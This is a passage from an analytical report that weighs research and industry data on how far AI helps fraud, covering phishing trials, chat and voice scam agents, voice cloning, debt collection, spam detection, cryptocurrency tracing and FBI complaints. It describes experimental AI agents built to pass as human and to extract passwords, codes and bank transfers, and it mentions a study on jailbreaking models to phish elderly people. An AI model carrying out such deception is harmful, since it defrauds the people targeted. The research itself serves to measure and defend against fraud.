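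That research barely helped with the third of staff who had the most public information, of whom 6.3% clicked on the AI-personalised emails and 5.5% on generic ones. Among the rest, personalisation doubled the click rate from about 6% to 12%. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI paraphrased long profiles more and kept fewer specific details from them, which made the emails vaguer. They also suggest that people with a large public presence may be warier.

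The AI's emails had less than half the click rate of the human expert's. But the expert needed seven minutes per email, while the software needed about 45 seconds on a single graphics processor. Generating 4,010 emails cost about $120, mostly for computing, or just under three cents each. That is close to the four cents per email in the 101-person trial, and both figures include the research.

At three cents per email, AI emails cost about 29 cents per click. Emails written by the human expert would cost $1.08 per click at the global average wage used by Heiding and colleagues, and about $16.60 at the US wage. So AI can be the better choice for a fraudster even though each AI email is much less likely to get a click.

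Compared with a generic mass email, a personalised email costs more but is more likely to get a click. Each additional click gained through personalisation costs about 66 cents. Under Heiding and colleagues' middle assumption, a click is worth about $3.20, which makes personalisation clearly profitable. Under their lowest assumption, a click is worth 82 cents, so the profit is small.

The two trials had different results on whether AI matches an expert, which differences in their models and tasks may explain. The campus trial used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of its time, while the Braunschweig trial used small open models that a criminal could run privately. ChatGPT wrote better profiles than these small models in a small test with consenting volunteers. One trial's expert wrote one email for all recipients, while the other's tailored each message. The Braunschweig trial offers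 the better comparison for tailored emails because the human and the AI used the same information and the same fake senders. However, both trials used models far behind those available in late 2026, so the gap between AI and experts could now be smaller or gone.

Earlier field trials used fixed templates, with no research on individual recipients. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested about 9,000 employees of a large public university with emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues, the AI emails did as well as human-written ones. They also describe a trial with more than 36,000 recipients at organisations of different sizes, in which AI emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. As with the generic emails at Braunschweig, neither AI nor human writers had a consistent advantage when both wrote the same kind of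 mass email.

### Trials without a suitable control

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older people who had volunteered for a behavioural study on emails. They were recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each received one to three messages, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. The paper calls them "compromised", but they had only opened a page that explained the study.

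Nobody in this trial received a human-written email or ordinary spam, so it shows that AI emails can get clicks from older people, but not whether AI made the emails more effective. Control groups from other trials can't settle this either. The click rate per email was 4.5%, well below the 12% for the control email in the campus trial but close to the roughly 4% for generic emails at Braunschweig. Click rates depend heavily on who the recipients are and what they expect, so a fair comparison needs people from the same pool.

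*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* compared AI-written phishing emails with real ones but, for ethical reasons, did not send any to targets. Five AI models wrote 17,916 emails based on public Instagram posts from 200 users. Then 70 people recruited online looked at screenshots of emails and rated how suspicious each seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI emails averaged 2.75, while real spear-phishing emails from an industry database averaged 4.44. The people who saw the AI emails gave genuine office emails an average of 3.11, rating them slightly more suspicious than the AI emails.

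The percentages from this study don't measure how often phishing emails succeed against victims. The raters were judging messages addressed to strangers, so they couldn't tell whether details such as the recipient's birthday or a friend's name were correct. They were also looking for signs of deception, which people reading their own email usually aren't. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, which probably contains too few convincing ones because someone had to recognise each email as phishing to report it.

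### Before and after the click

These trials also avoid much of the difficulty of getting an email delivered. At Braunschweig, the researchers had the university's spam filter let all their messages through. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails, which suggests that well-written emails from unfamiliar senders pass easily. But Czybik and colleagues say that their sender names would have given the filter a reliable signal once it had seen a pattern. Their campaign was only a few thousand emails, and a fraudster who sends millions creates such patterns quickly.

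AI may also improve filters. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were, it flagged all 51 AI-written ones from their trial, while GPT-4o flagged 15%. Screening cost $3 to $9 per thousand emails. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. That rate would make the filter unusable in an ordinary inbox.

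After someone clicks on a phishing email, the fraudster still has to get something of value. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 employees received between 2016 and 2020, before AI-written phishing was common. The employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails. In campaigns that asked for login details, employees entered them in response to 2.99% of emails. Very roughly, one click in four led to a password, which a fraudster would still have to use to get money.

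A smaller share of clicks may lead to a payment for the emails that get the most clicks. Someone who follows a password-reset link expects to type a password, but someone who opens a conference invitation may only be curious and may leave when the page asks for a login. In the campus trial, the AI emails got 4.7 times as many clicks as the control email. That advantage would disappear if each AI click were about a fifth as likely to lead to a payment as a control click, and none of the click rates rule this out.

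Banks and other safeguards can also stop a fraud at a late stage. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

A trial that sends each person one email can't measure the effect of sending many. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, 20% of people who clicked in one campaign clicked again in the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. If those rates held over ten campaigns, about 63% of employees would click at least once, although only one in eight clicks on any given email. A fraudster who sends ten emails instead of one could therefore get most of a workforce to click without writing a better email.

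Repetition may also make people more careful. At Braunschweig, training emails in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, and a similar message in the later trial had a rate of 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues think growing awareness may explain the lower rate, but staff holidays and inactive accounts could too.

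## Experiments with longer conversations and cloned voices

Most of the labour in frauds such as romance-baiting goes into conversation, which is also where victims decide whether to trust the fraudster. An AI that was cheaper and more convincing than a human operator would both cut the cost per attempt and raise the conversion rate. Conversation is therefore the strongest test of what AI can do for fraud.

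Experiments on conversation measure four outcomes: detection (whether people notice they are dealing with AI), trust (how they say they feel about the other party), compliance (whether they do what the other party asks), and payment (whether they hand over money). Researchers measure payment least often.

### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues tested the trust-building phase of romance-baiting on 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, while GPT-4o summarised the chats and took over during outages.

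The researchers' software broke the model's replies into short bursts and added typos and delays, because an ordinary chatbot's instant, long, flawless replies would have given it away. The software also restarted the conversation after long silences. Each morning it gave the model a persona, summaries of the previous days and an agenda. On day four the persona had a fever. On day five it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on day seven it asked the volunteer to install the app and review it. The human partners had similar personas and followed the same general plan.

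Afterwards the volunteers rated both partners on several trust questionnaires. The AI's overall score was higher (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both partners equally). Its lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and on a scale of personal connection (p = 0.020), which asked, for example, whether the chats made the volunteer feel less lonely. The evidence was weaker for a scale of online trust (p = 0.085) and for reliability (p = 0.076), which probably matters more than personal connection when someone asks for money.

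On the last day, 46% of the volunteers installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended, probably 10 and 4 of the 22 people. Because every volunteer had both an AI and a human partner, the right test compares the number who complied only with the AI to the number who complied only with the human. We can't tell from the percentages how many complied with both, so the table gives an exact test result for each possibility.

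| Complied with both | Only with the AI | Only with the human | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but it meets the usual 5% standard only in the first row, where everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI did better, but the difference could be due to chance.

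The two partners also recommended different apps under different pretexts. The human suggested a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred the other partner's productivity app. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which made it safer to install something for them than for a stranger. No money was at stake, and Gressel and colleagues say that the compliance rates don't predict financial losses.

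Of the 32 people who started the main study, 10 withdrew because they lacked time or interest. Counting them as failures, as a fraudster would, lowers the compliance rates to about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. Even these rates are probably too high for a real scam, because the daily minimum kept people talking who might otherwise have stopped replying.

The AI's opponents were beginners, university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, with months of practice, would probably do better, so the trial doesn't settle whether AI can beat an experienced scammer. But both models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be more convincing.

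The volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and one described it as a very good listener. Its appeal may have come partly from skill and partly from constant availability. Workers in scam compounds handle dozens of conversations at once, so each target gets little attention, whereas software can give everyone prompt and patient replies. If this attention explains the AI's higher trust scores, then the cheap labour that multiplies attempts also raises the success rate, and the two effects are hard to separate even in principle.

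When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since nearly all the volunteers who had become suspicious during the week had accepted the AI's excuses. The volunteers could also compare the AI with a human partner, which a scam victim can't do.

### AI telephone agents

Telephone fraud needs a caller for every conversation, so automating it could also save a lot of labour. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, built an early agent that could talk to a victim while operating a web browser. In a bank scam, it asked for the victim's login details, entered them on the Bank of America website, asked for the security code sent to the victim's phone and transferred the money. This took 26 browser actions and about three minutes.

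The researchers tried five scams five times each, and the agent completed 9 of the 25 attempts (36%). A researcher played a gullible victim who readily gave up the details, so this rate measures only how often the agent could carry out a scam once someone believed it. Many attempts failed because the agent misheard something, such as a password.

Fang and colleagues put the cost at under $0.75 per successful scam, but they counted only the runs that worked. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1.80 on average, and each successful bank transfer scam, which worked once in five tries, cost about $12.55.

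In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI caller could persuade people to disclose sensitive information. Their system, ViKing, connected GPT-4 Turbo to speech recognition, a synthetic voice and a telephone line. They paid 240 people recruited online to play a secretary at a fictitious company and take three calls. In one call, ViKing tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, or the secretary's password or social security number.

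The scam calls succeeded with 124 people, or 52%. The rate was 77% among people who got no warning and 33% among those who had been told in a video that phone scammers had targeted the company. The average call cost 38.5 cents, including 28 cents for the synthetic voice. Counting failed calls, each success cost between 50 cents and $1.16, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned the participants.

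After the researchers told participants that the caller was an AI, 82% said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges. That group must include at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed the secret, even if everyone outside it also disclosed it. Some of the reported suspicion may be hindsight, but the result suggests that an AI caller doesn't need to pass as human to get information. Companies also use automated callers for honest purposes, so a synthetic voice is not proof of fraud.

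The disclosure rates can't be applied to real employees because the secrets were invented, participants lost nothing by revealing them, and they were paid to act like helpful secretaries. The comparison with a human caller is more useful, since it used the same role-play. A professional ethical hacker, someone companies hire to test their security, called 20 people who had received the strongest warning and obtained the social security number from 10 of them. ViKing obtained it from 8 of 20. The difference could easily be chance, but with groups this small, ViKing's true success rate could be anywhere from 37 percentage points below the professional's to 19 points above it.

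Whether ViKing saves money depends on whom it replaces. Its scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average. Paying a person for that time would cost $1.05 at the US wage used in the 101-person email trial, but only 7 cents at the global average wage. ViKing was therefore much cheaper than an American caller but several times as expensive as a caller on the global average wage. Counting the time human callers spend dialling and waiting would narrow the gap with the lower-paid caller, and AI prices have fallen since OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023. Still, the calculation agrees with scam-compound insiders, who said trafficked labour was cheaper than AI.

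In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), 4,100 US adults heard a recording or read a transcript of a call and rated it. For the scam calls, 16.5% said they would or might comply. That figure reflects what people said they would do, including those who were unsure, and nobody spoke to an AI. But the study is far larger than the others, and it includes human voices for comparison, which scored about the same as the best AI voices.

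The researchers conclude that the main risk from current AI calls is cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion. They estimate that a human caller paid US wages would lose about $27 an hour, while the profitable AI voices would make $1 to $3. This result, too, depends on the wage. If they assumed the US wage from the email trial, $34.55 an hour, a human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour before wages. At the global average wage of $2.25, that caller would net about $5 an hour, more than the AI.

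AI agents have also called people who hadn't volunteered for a study. At the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention, two experienced human callers competed against an AI calling system (IT Brew, 2024). IBM's *John Henry vs. the chatbot* describes the contest from the viewpoint of one of the human competitors, an IBM employee. A single contest is weak evidence of how often either side would succeed.

DEF CON later held a contest only for AI agents, in which five teams' agents phoned people at assigned companies. *Hacking the Human Voice* describes the winning entry, from the security firm DirectDefense. The agent combined commercial calling software with GPT-4o and replied in under 0.8 seconds, whereas ViKing's average delay exceeded two seconds in about a quarter of calls. It persuaded one person to open a phishing link and read out an error code. That person hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment,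 so the compliance was real, but the firm doesn't give the number of calls or a success rate.

### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

In most of these experiments, the AI did something a human caller could also do. Voice cloning lets a fraudster sound like a particular relative or manager, which few human callers could do, so it might raise the success rate even compared with a skilled human.

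Most research on cloned voices measures detection. In the largest experiment, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about recordings from 138 speech systems. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in comparable results from 2021. But they recognised only 64.1% of genuine recordings as real, compared with 72.7% in the 2021 results.

People doubted more real voices but caught no more fakes, which suggests that the fakes have become harder to tell from real speech. Greater suspicion alone would have led people to catch more fakes too. They were least accurate on fakes from commercial systems and systems built like language models, at 61% to 66%, compared with 75–77% for older designs. Practice helped, but in an earlier large experiment described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), hearing examples of fakes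 beforehand improved accuracy only slightly.

Results vary widely between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a study in which people had only a 37% success rate at recognising a clone of a professor they knew. In another study, accuracy was 16% for recordings that mixed real and fake speech. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most such tests use short clips of neutral or scripted sentences without context. In a real call, the listener also has a story to check and can ask questions, but may be frightened or in a hurry.

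Impersonation depends less on whether a voice sounds artificial than on whether it sounds like the right person. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) reports an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners identified AI voices as artificial about 60% of the time, but judged a clone to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time.

How well people detect AI voices is also a poor guide to whether they comply. In the survey of 4,100 people, how persuasive listeners found the caller predicted compliance better than how human the caller sounded. Listeners labelled 70% of AI voices correctly but recognised only 24–46% of human callers as human. Their average accuracy across the two was 47–58%, close to guessing, so they were mostly suspicious of everyone.

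In that survey, a cloned voice of a sister in distress had the highest compliance rate, 36%. A human voice asking for a donation reached 33%, so a good story can work nearly as well without cloning. To isolate the effect of the clone, researchers would also need to test the sister's story in an unfamiliar voice.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* comes closer to a real family-emergency scam. The 2025 study recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice and called the other from what looked like the first person's number. Its interviews suggest that this combination is highly persuasive. However, the familiar number may have mattered as much as the familiar voice, and scammers need more than a voice model to fake a number. With 14 participants and no comparison call, the study can't separate the two effects or estimate a success rate. The participants saw no immediate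 defence except agreeing on a secret codeword with family and friends.

The evidence on live video impersonation is even thinner. Fang and colleagues cite the best-known case, in which an engineering company lost $25 million after an employee joined a video call with a deepfaked finance chief. But we can't tell from one success how many similar calls failed.

### Calls that ask for real money

The best experimental evidence on whether AI callers can get people to pay comes from legitimate debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that uses both AI and human callers to chase late payments. The lender took a random sample of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). AI callers handled half of them for the first five days, and humans handled the other half throughout.

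By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the humans had. The share of borrowers who promised to pay in the first call they answered was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise made to an AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

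When humans took over the AI's cases on day six, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30. Senior staff similarly take over for the final stage of romance-baiting, so using a weak AI in the earlier stages might reduce the fraudsters' success only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because a borrower still owes the debt after a bad call, whereas a scam target can block the number and never speak to the senior staff.

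Even with callers' wages deducted, the AI was less cost-effective than human callers, except on small debts, where it matched them. This fits the economics of targeting, since a cheap but less persuasive caller is most useful when there is little money to collect from each person.

The debt-collection system dates from around 2021, before ChatGPT, and its largest upgrade raised collections by only 3 percentage points. A modern model might do much better. A fraudster's AI could also pretend to be human. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier sales experiment in which Luo and colleagues (2019) found that AI callers sold an attractive loan renewal as well as proficient human callers did, but success fell by 80% when the AI said at the start that it was an AI.

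Another difference is that callers in one experiment offered people something attractive, while callers in the other asked them to give up money. AI may therefore match human callers sooner in frauds that promise a profit, such as fake investments, than in those that demand payment, such as fake tax bills.

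## What malicious messages and cryptocurrency payments show

Experiments show what AI can do, but criminals may use it differently. Real attacks leave traces that researchers can study in bulk. Security firms keep the emails and fake websites they catch, and cryptocurrency payments stay on public ledgers.

### How much malicious email AI writes

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) made the most careful measurement, in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. They analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that the security firm Barracuda Networks had identified as malicious or unsolicited between February 2022 and April 2025.

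Nobody can tell for certain whether AI wrote a particular email, so the researchers used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a dividing line. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before then, so a detector that labels one of them as AI-written has made a mistake. The share of these older emails that it mislabels is its false-alarm rate. The researchers also had language models write malicious emails, to test the detectors on text known to be AI-written.

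Three detection methods all showed a steady increase in AI-written malicious email after ChatGPT's release. By the most precise method's estimate, AI wrote at least 51% of spam by April 2025 but only 14% of business email compromise messages, which seem to come from an employee's superior or colleague and ask for a money transfer.

The accuracy of such estimates depends on two error rates:

> share flagged = AI share × catch rate + (1 − AI share) × false-alarm rate

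Suppose a detector flags 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise as AI-written, and consider two invented sets of error rates. If it catches every AI email but also flags 5% of human ones, the true AI shares are 48% and 9.5%. If it flags only 1% of human emails but misses 30% of AI ones, the true shares are 72% and 19%. False alarms therefore distort the business figure much more than the spam figure. Missed AI emails make both figures too low, and a detector that rarely raises false alarms may miss many of them.

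The method also assumes that human scammers still write as they did in 2022. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so if AI helps messages get past filters, AI's true share of malicious email is higher than the estimate.

Chen and colleagues cite a much higher figure from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, which claims that 82% of phishing emails use language models. "Use" could mean many things, and phishing overlaps only partly with the two categories in the Barracuda data. The lower figures deserve more weight because the researchers calibrated their detectors on emails that predate ChatGPT.

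### What criminals use it for

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI-written emails were more formal than human ones, had fewer grammatical mistakes, and conveyed about the same urgency. It concludes that attackers are mainly using AI to polish their emails and perhaps their English. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Hao similarly says that attackers are using the same strategies with better writing.

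Some of the spam consisted of reworded copies of a single message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send several versions to see which gets the best response, but the emails don't show whether anyone compared the responses. Rewording also helps messages get past filters that look for repeated text. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao said the two main uses of AI were evading filters and fixing errors.

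Getting past filters is probably worth more to a spammer than writing emails more cheaply, because it lowers the cost of each delivered email even if nobody finds the message more convincing.

In business email compromise, the fraudster writes to a few carefully chosen people and can make a lot from one success, so being believed matters far more than saving a few minutes of writing. If AI had made these requests much more convincing, such fraudsters would probably have adopted it quickly. Their slow adoption is weak evidence that it hadn't, at least by April 2025. The evidence is weak because many of these messages are short, which gives a detector little text to judge, and because models have improved a lot since then.

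Older phishing data also shows little sign of AI being used to research each recipient, the use that worked best in the email trials. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* sampled 6,000 real phishing emails from an industry database and classified 3,937 as spear phishing. It found personalisation in only 8.6% of even these, compared with 75–92% of the AI-written test emails.

The database includes emails from before AI was widely available, so this doesn't show that personalisation is still rare. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* says that job roles, reporting lines and social media activity now often appear in phishing messages, though it doesn't say how often. The trials suggest that AI has raised click rates only a little if criminals mostly use it to polish generic messages, but it may have raised them much more if they now use it to research their targets.

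### Why the AI share doesn't reveal volume or success

If AI now writes 51% of spam, the total amount of spam could have risen, stayed the same or fallen since ChatGPT came out. It has roughly doubled if people still write as much spam as they did before, but it hasn't changed if spammers have just switched from writing their own messages to having AI write them. For business email compromise, the same calculation gives an increase of about 16% if human-written attacks held steady, and none if AI only replaced them.

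To compare success rates, we would need to know what share of victims fell for AI-written emails. If AI wrote 51% of the emails and those emails produced 51% of the victims, they would work as well as human-written ones. If they produced 68% of the victims, they would work about twice as well. We can't calculate this from a collection of intercepted emails because it doesn't record who paid.

Widespread use of AI in spam doesn't show that the spam persuades many people either. Asaf Cidon, who co-wrote the study, told Columbia Magazine that phishing is profitable even though it fails to trick most people.

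### Counting scams

Security firms are detecting many more scams. *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the internet infrastructure company Akamai recorded about 6.4 million online scams from April to June 2026, up from 3.2 million from July to September 2025. The data, from Akamai's partner Bolster AI, cover frauds such as fake stores, investment scams and tech-support scams. Phishing detections, which Akamai counts separately, rose by 61%.

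Gen, which makes the antivirus products Norton and Avast, blocked 114.2 million fake-shop attacks in the first half of 2026 (Gen, 2026). That was more than double the earlier level (Lagonsin, 2026, *Fake shop scams more than double in first half of 2026*). Gen's count of imposter scams rose by 387%.

Neither firm counts attempts directly. A fake store might attract thousands of people or nobody. In one extreme case, criminals used a Chinese-language phishing kit called Lighthouse to create about 200,000 fraudulent websites in 20 days. These sites attracted well over a million potential victims, an average of more than five per site. Lighthouse supplies hundreds of website templates, so criminals can produce sites on this scale without generative AI.

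Gen's blocks are a closer measure of attempts, since each one presumably means that a customer encountered a scam, but they also depend on how many customers Gen has and what its software recognises. Gen's study of advertising is a closer measure still. Scam-related ads made up nearly a third of the ads it analysed from Meta's platforms in the EU and UK, and people saw them more than 304 million times in less than a month. The study covers only that short period, so it doesn't show whether AI increased these figures. It does show that fraudsters can pay an advertising platform for a huge audience, which a language model can't provide.

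Some of the increase in detections probably comes from better detection, since Akamai says security teams now use AI to cut investigations from days to less than an hour. A firm can also find more scams by searching more of the internet. Better detection alone can double a firm's count only if the firm started out catching no more than half of all scams, but it can still account for part of a rise. If Bolster AI's detection rate had risen from 40% to 60%, for example, a doubled count would mean only a third more scams.

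AI can also inflate the counts. Help Net Security describes malicious files that work identically but differ slightly, so each has its own digital fingerprint. If a firm counts each variant as a new attack, a campaign that uses a thousand variants will be recorded as a thousand attacks, even if the criminals sent no more messages than before.

The average lifespan of phishing attacks also fell, from 48 days in late 2025 to 22 days in the second quarter of 2026, which Akamai attributes partly to AI. If this is how long a phishing site stays in use, criminals need 2.2 times as many new sites to keep the same number running. Detections rose by only 61%, so the number of sites running at any one time would have fallen by about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the two changes may not cover exactly the same months, and Akamai's scam count may follow a different pattern. But it shows how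 a firm can detect many more phishing sites while the public encounters no more of them.

The number of scams has probably risen all the same, since Bolster AI and Gen collect their data in different ways and both found increases of about twofold or more. Neither firm's data separates AI from other causes, such as phishing kits, and both firms sell protection against the threats they count. Losses in cryptocurrency complaints to the FBI grew much more slowly, by 22% in 2025 according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*, though that figure covers a mostly earlier period.

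### Payments to AI vendors

Cryptocurrency ledgers record money that has changed hands, so they don't count scams that nobody fell for. The best-known evidence of this kind is the Chainalysis comparison of scams with and without links to AI vendors. The firm's head of cyber threat intelligence gave the details to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026).

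Chainalysis counts a scam as AI-linked if it can trace a payment between the scam's cryptocurrency wallets and a vendor of AI tools. These vendors are mostly Chinese businesses on the messaging app Telegram that sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

| Measure | With AI link | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue per operation, average | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
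| Revenue per day, median | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Transfers per day, average | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
| Daily revenue divided by transfers | $138 | $133 | 1.04 |

The last row is not a Chainalysis figure. It suggests that AI-linked operations earn more per day almost entirely because they receive more payments, since the payments are only about 4% larger.

But the division uses the median revenue and the mean number of transfers. A few huge operations can raise a mean a great deal but barely affect a median, which is the middle value. For example, suppose three scams take in $100, $500 and $30,000 a day through 1, 4 and 60 transfers. Their payments average $100, $125 and $500, but the median revenue divided by the mean number of transfers is $23, far below all three. This probably explains why $138 is so much lower than the average scam loss of $2,764 that Chainalysis reports for 2025.

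The comparison between the two groups would still hold if the mixing distorted both equally. But in the table, AI-linked operations earned 9.3 times as much per day and only 4.5 times as much in total, which is a reason to doubt that it did. Either they lasted about half as long as the others, or the gap between the median and the mean differs between the groups.

Using only the means avoids the problem. If both groups' operations lasted equally long, the AI-linked ones collected 4.5 times the money through nine times as many transfers, so their average payment was about half as large. Their average payment would be larger only if the AI-linked operations lasted less than half as long as the others. So it is fairly plausible that AI-linked operations receive more payments rather than larger ones, but the published figures don't prove it.

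Burns Koven sees evidence of both effects. She takes the number of transfers to mean that AI helps scammers reach and manage more victims, and the higher revenue to mean that it makes larger scams more persuasive. But if payments are about the same size in both groups, the higher revenue comes from more transfers and adds no evidence about persuasion. The number of transfers can't separate the two effects either, because it counts only successes.

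### Do AI tools make scams bigger, or do big scams buy AI tools?

A large operation has more money for software, more staff to use it and more reason to try new products. It also makes more payments, so Chainalysis has more chances to spot one to an AI vendor. Both factors would make AI-linked scams look bigger even if the tools had no effect.

The testimony's figures for other criminal products suggest that who buys a product matters a lot. Scams that use phishing kits are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and their average payment is four times as large. Scams that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective, with payments twice as large. If these ratios measured the effect of the products themselves, a phishing kit would be worth about 150 times as much to a scammer as AI. Much more likely, serious professionals buy kits and accounts while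 small-time scammers don't. The same is probably true of face-swapping software, so some, and possibly all, of AI's 4.5-fold advantage comes from who buys it.

The comparison is also biased in the other direction. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. Their scams are counted in the group without a visible link, which makes the two groups more alike and understates any effect AI has.

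This problem will grow as more criminals use AI. *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the tracing firm TRM Labs scores AI adoption in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. Once nearly every scammer uses AI, a payment to a Telegram vendor will show little more than where the scammer shops.

A better test would compare the same operations before and after their first payment to a vendor, alongside similar operations that hadn't yet bought anything. Chainalysis has the dates of payments, so it could probably do this. If transfers jumped soon after the purchase, that would be much stronger evidence that AI caused the increase, though it still wouldn't show whether AI helped the operations reach more people or persuade more of the people they reached.

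Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells tracing services and a fraud-prevention product called Alterya, which it recommends by name in the testimony while asking Congress to have regulators encourage such technology. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want to see the underlying data.

### Changes over time

Chainalysis's yearly totals suggest a different conclusion from its comparison of operations. The firm estimates that cryptocurrency scams took in $17 billion in 2025 and more than $12 billion in each of the previous few years. Revenue therefore grew by at most about 40% in 2025, while the average loss rose 3.5-fold. If both figures cover the same scams, the number of losses fell by at least about 60%.

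On this evidence, scammers made more money in 2025 by taking more from fewer people. Chainalysis, quoted in Investment Executive, says the larger losses indicate "more sophisticated targeting and victim profiling". AI could have helped with that, but these totals combine scammers who used it with those who didn't.

The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because the recent totals are incomplete. Chainalysis had identified only about $14 billion of the $17 billion when Burns Koven testified, and it expected to find the rest later. Such revisions can be large. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate for all illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023 to $46.1 billion, from $24.2 billion a year earlier. If investigators tend to find the biggest scams first, the average loss for the latest year will look too high until they add the small ones.

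The timing of payments suggests that people still do some of the work in romance-baiting scams. Since around 2022, payments to these scams have dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, even after Chainalysis adjusts for trends and seasons. If AI were running the scams from start to finish, the payments should continue through the week. Investment and romance scams used to need trained staff for weeks of conversation, which limited how many people a network could work on. The holiday drop casts some doubt on The Next Web's argument that generative AI removed this limit.

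Burns Koven uses the holiday dip to show that the scams depend on people in East and Southeast Asia, not to measure automation. The dip could also come from launderers, rather than message writers, taking the week off. Either way, the money still depended on human work. If AI takes over more of that work, the dip should shrink, which anyone with the payment data could check every year.

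## What complaint figures and victim surveys show

Complaints to the authorities cover all kinds of payment, including the card payments and bank transfers that cryptocurrency ledgers leave out. Some also include the victim's account of how the fraud worked. In the United States, many complaints go to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. Of the complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mention AI, and these account for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. This was the first annual report with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, so its AI figures can't show a trend.

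### How a complaint gets the AI label

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence, even if nobody has established that the fraudster used it. The label therefore depends on what victims noticed and thought worth mentioning.

Victims are unlikely to notice the most common uses of generative AI. Insiders from scam compounds described routinely using it to translate messages and draft replies, but the victim sees only a fluent message and has no reason to suspect that the sender doesn't speak English. A deepfake video with badly matched lips is much easier to spot.

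Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, or about 0.5%, mention AI. The detectors that Hao and colleagues ran on malicious email attributed 14% of business email compromise messages to AI by April 2025. If AI-written messages succeed about as often as the others, the complaint figures identify only roughly one in 25 of the frauds that used them.

The label can also include frauds that used no AI. Someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading bot" would naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if the bot was only a web page showing invented profits. AI is a common sales pitch for dubious investments. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, describes cases against companies that exaggerated how much their AI could increase customers' earnings.

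Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, about 7% of the more than $8 billion people reported losing to investment fraud. The FBI takes the gap between the two figures as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. That may well be true, but the gap would be the same if AI had played no part in the other 93%.

### Why AI-related complaints involve larger losses

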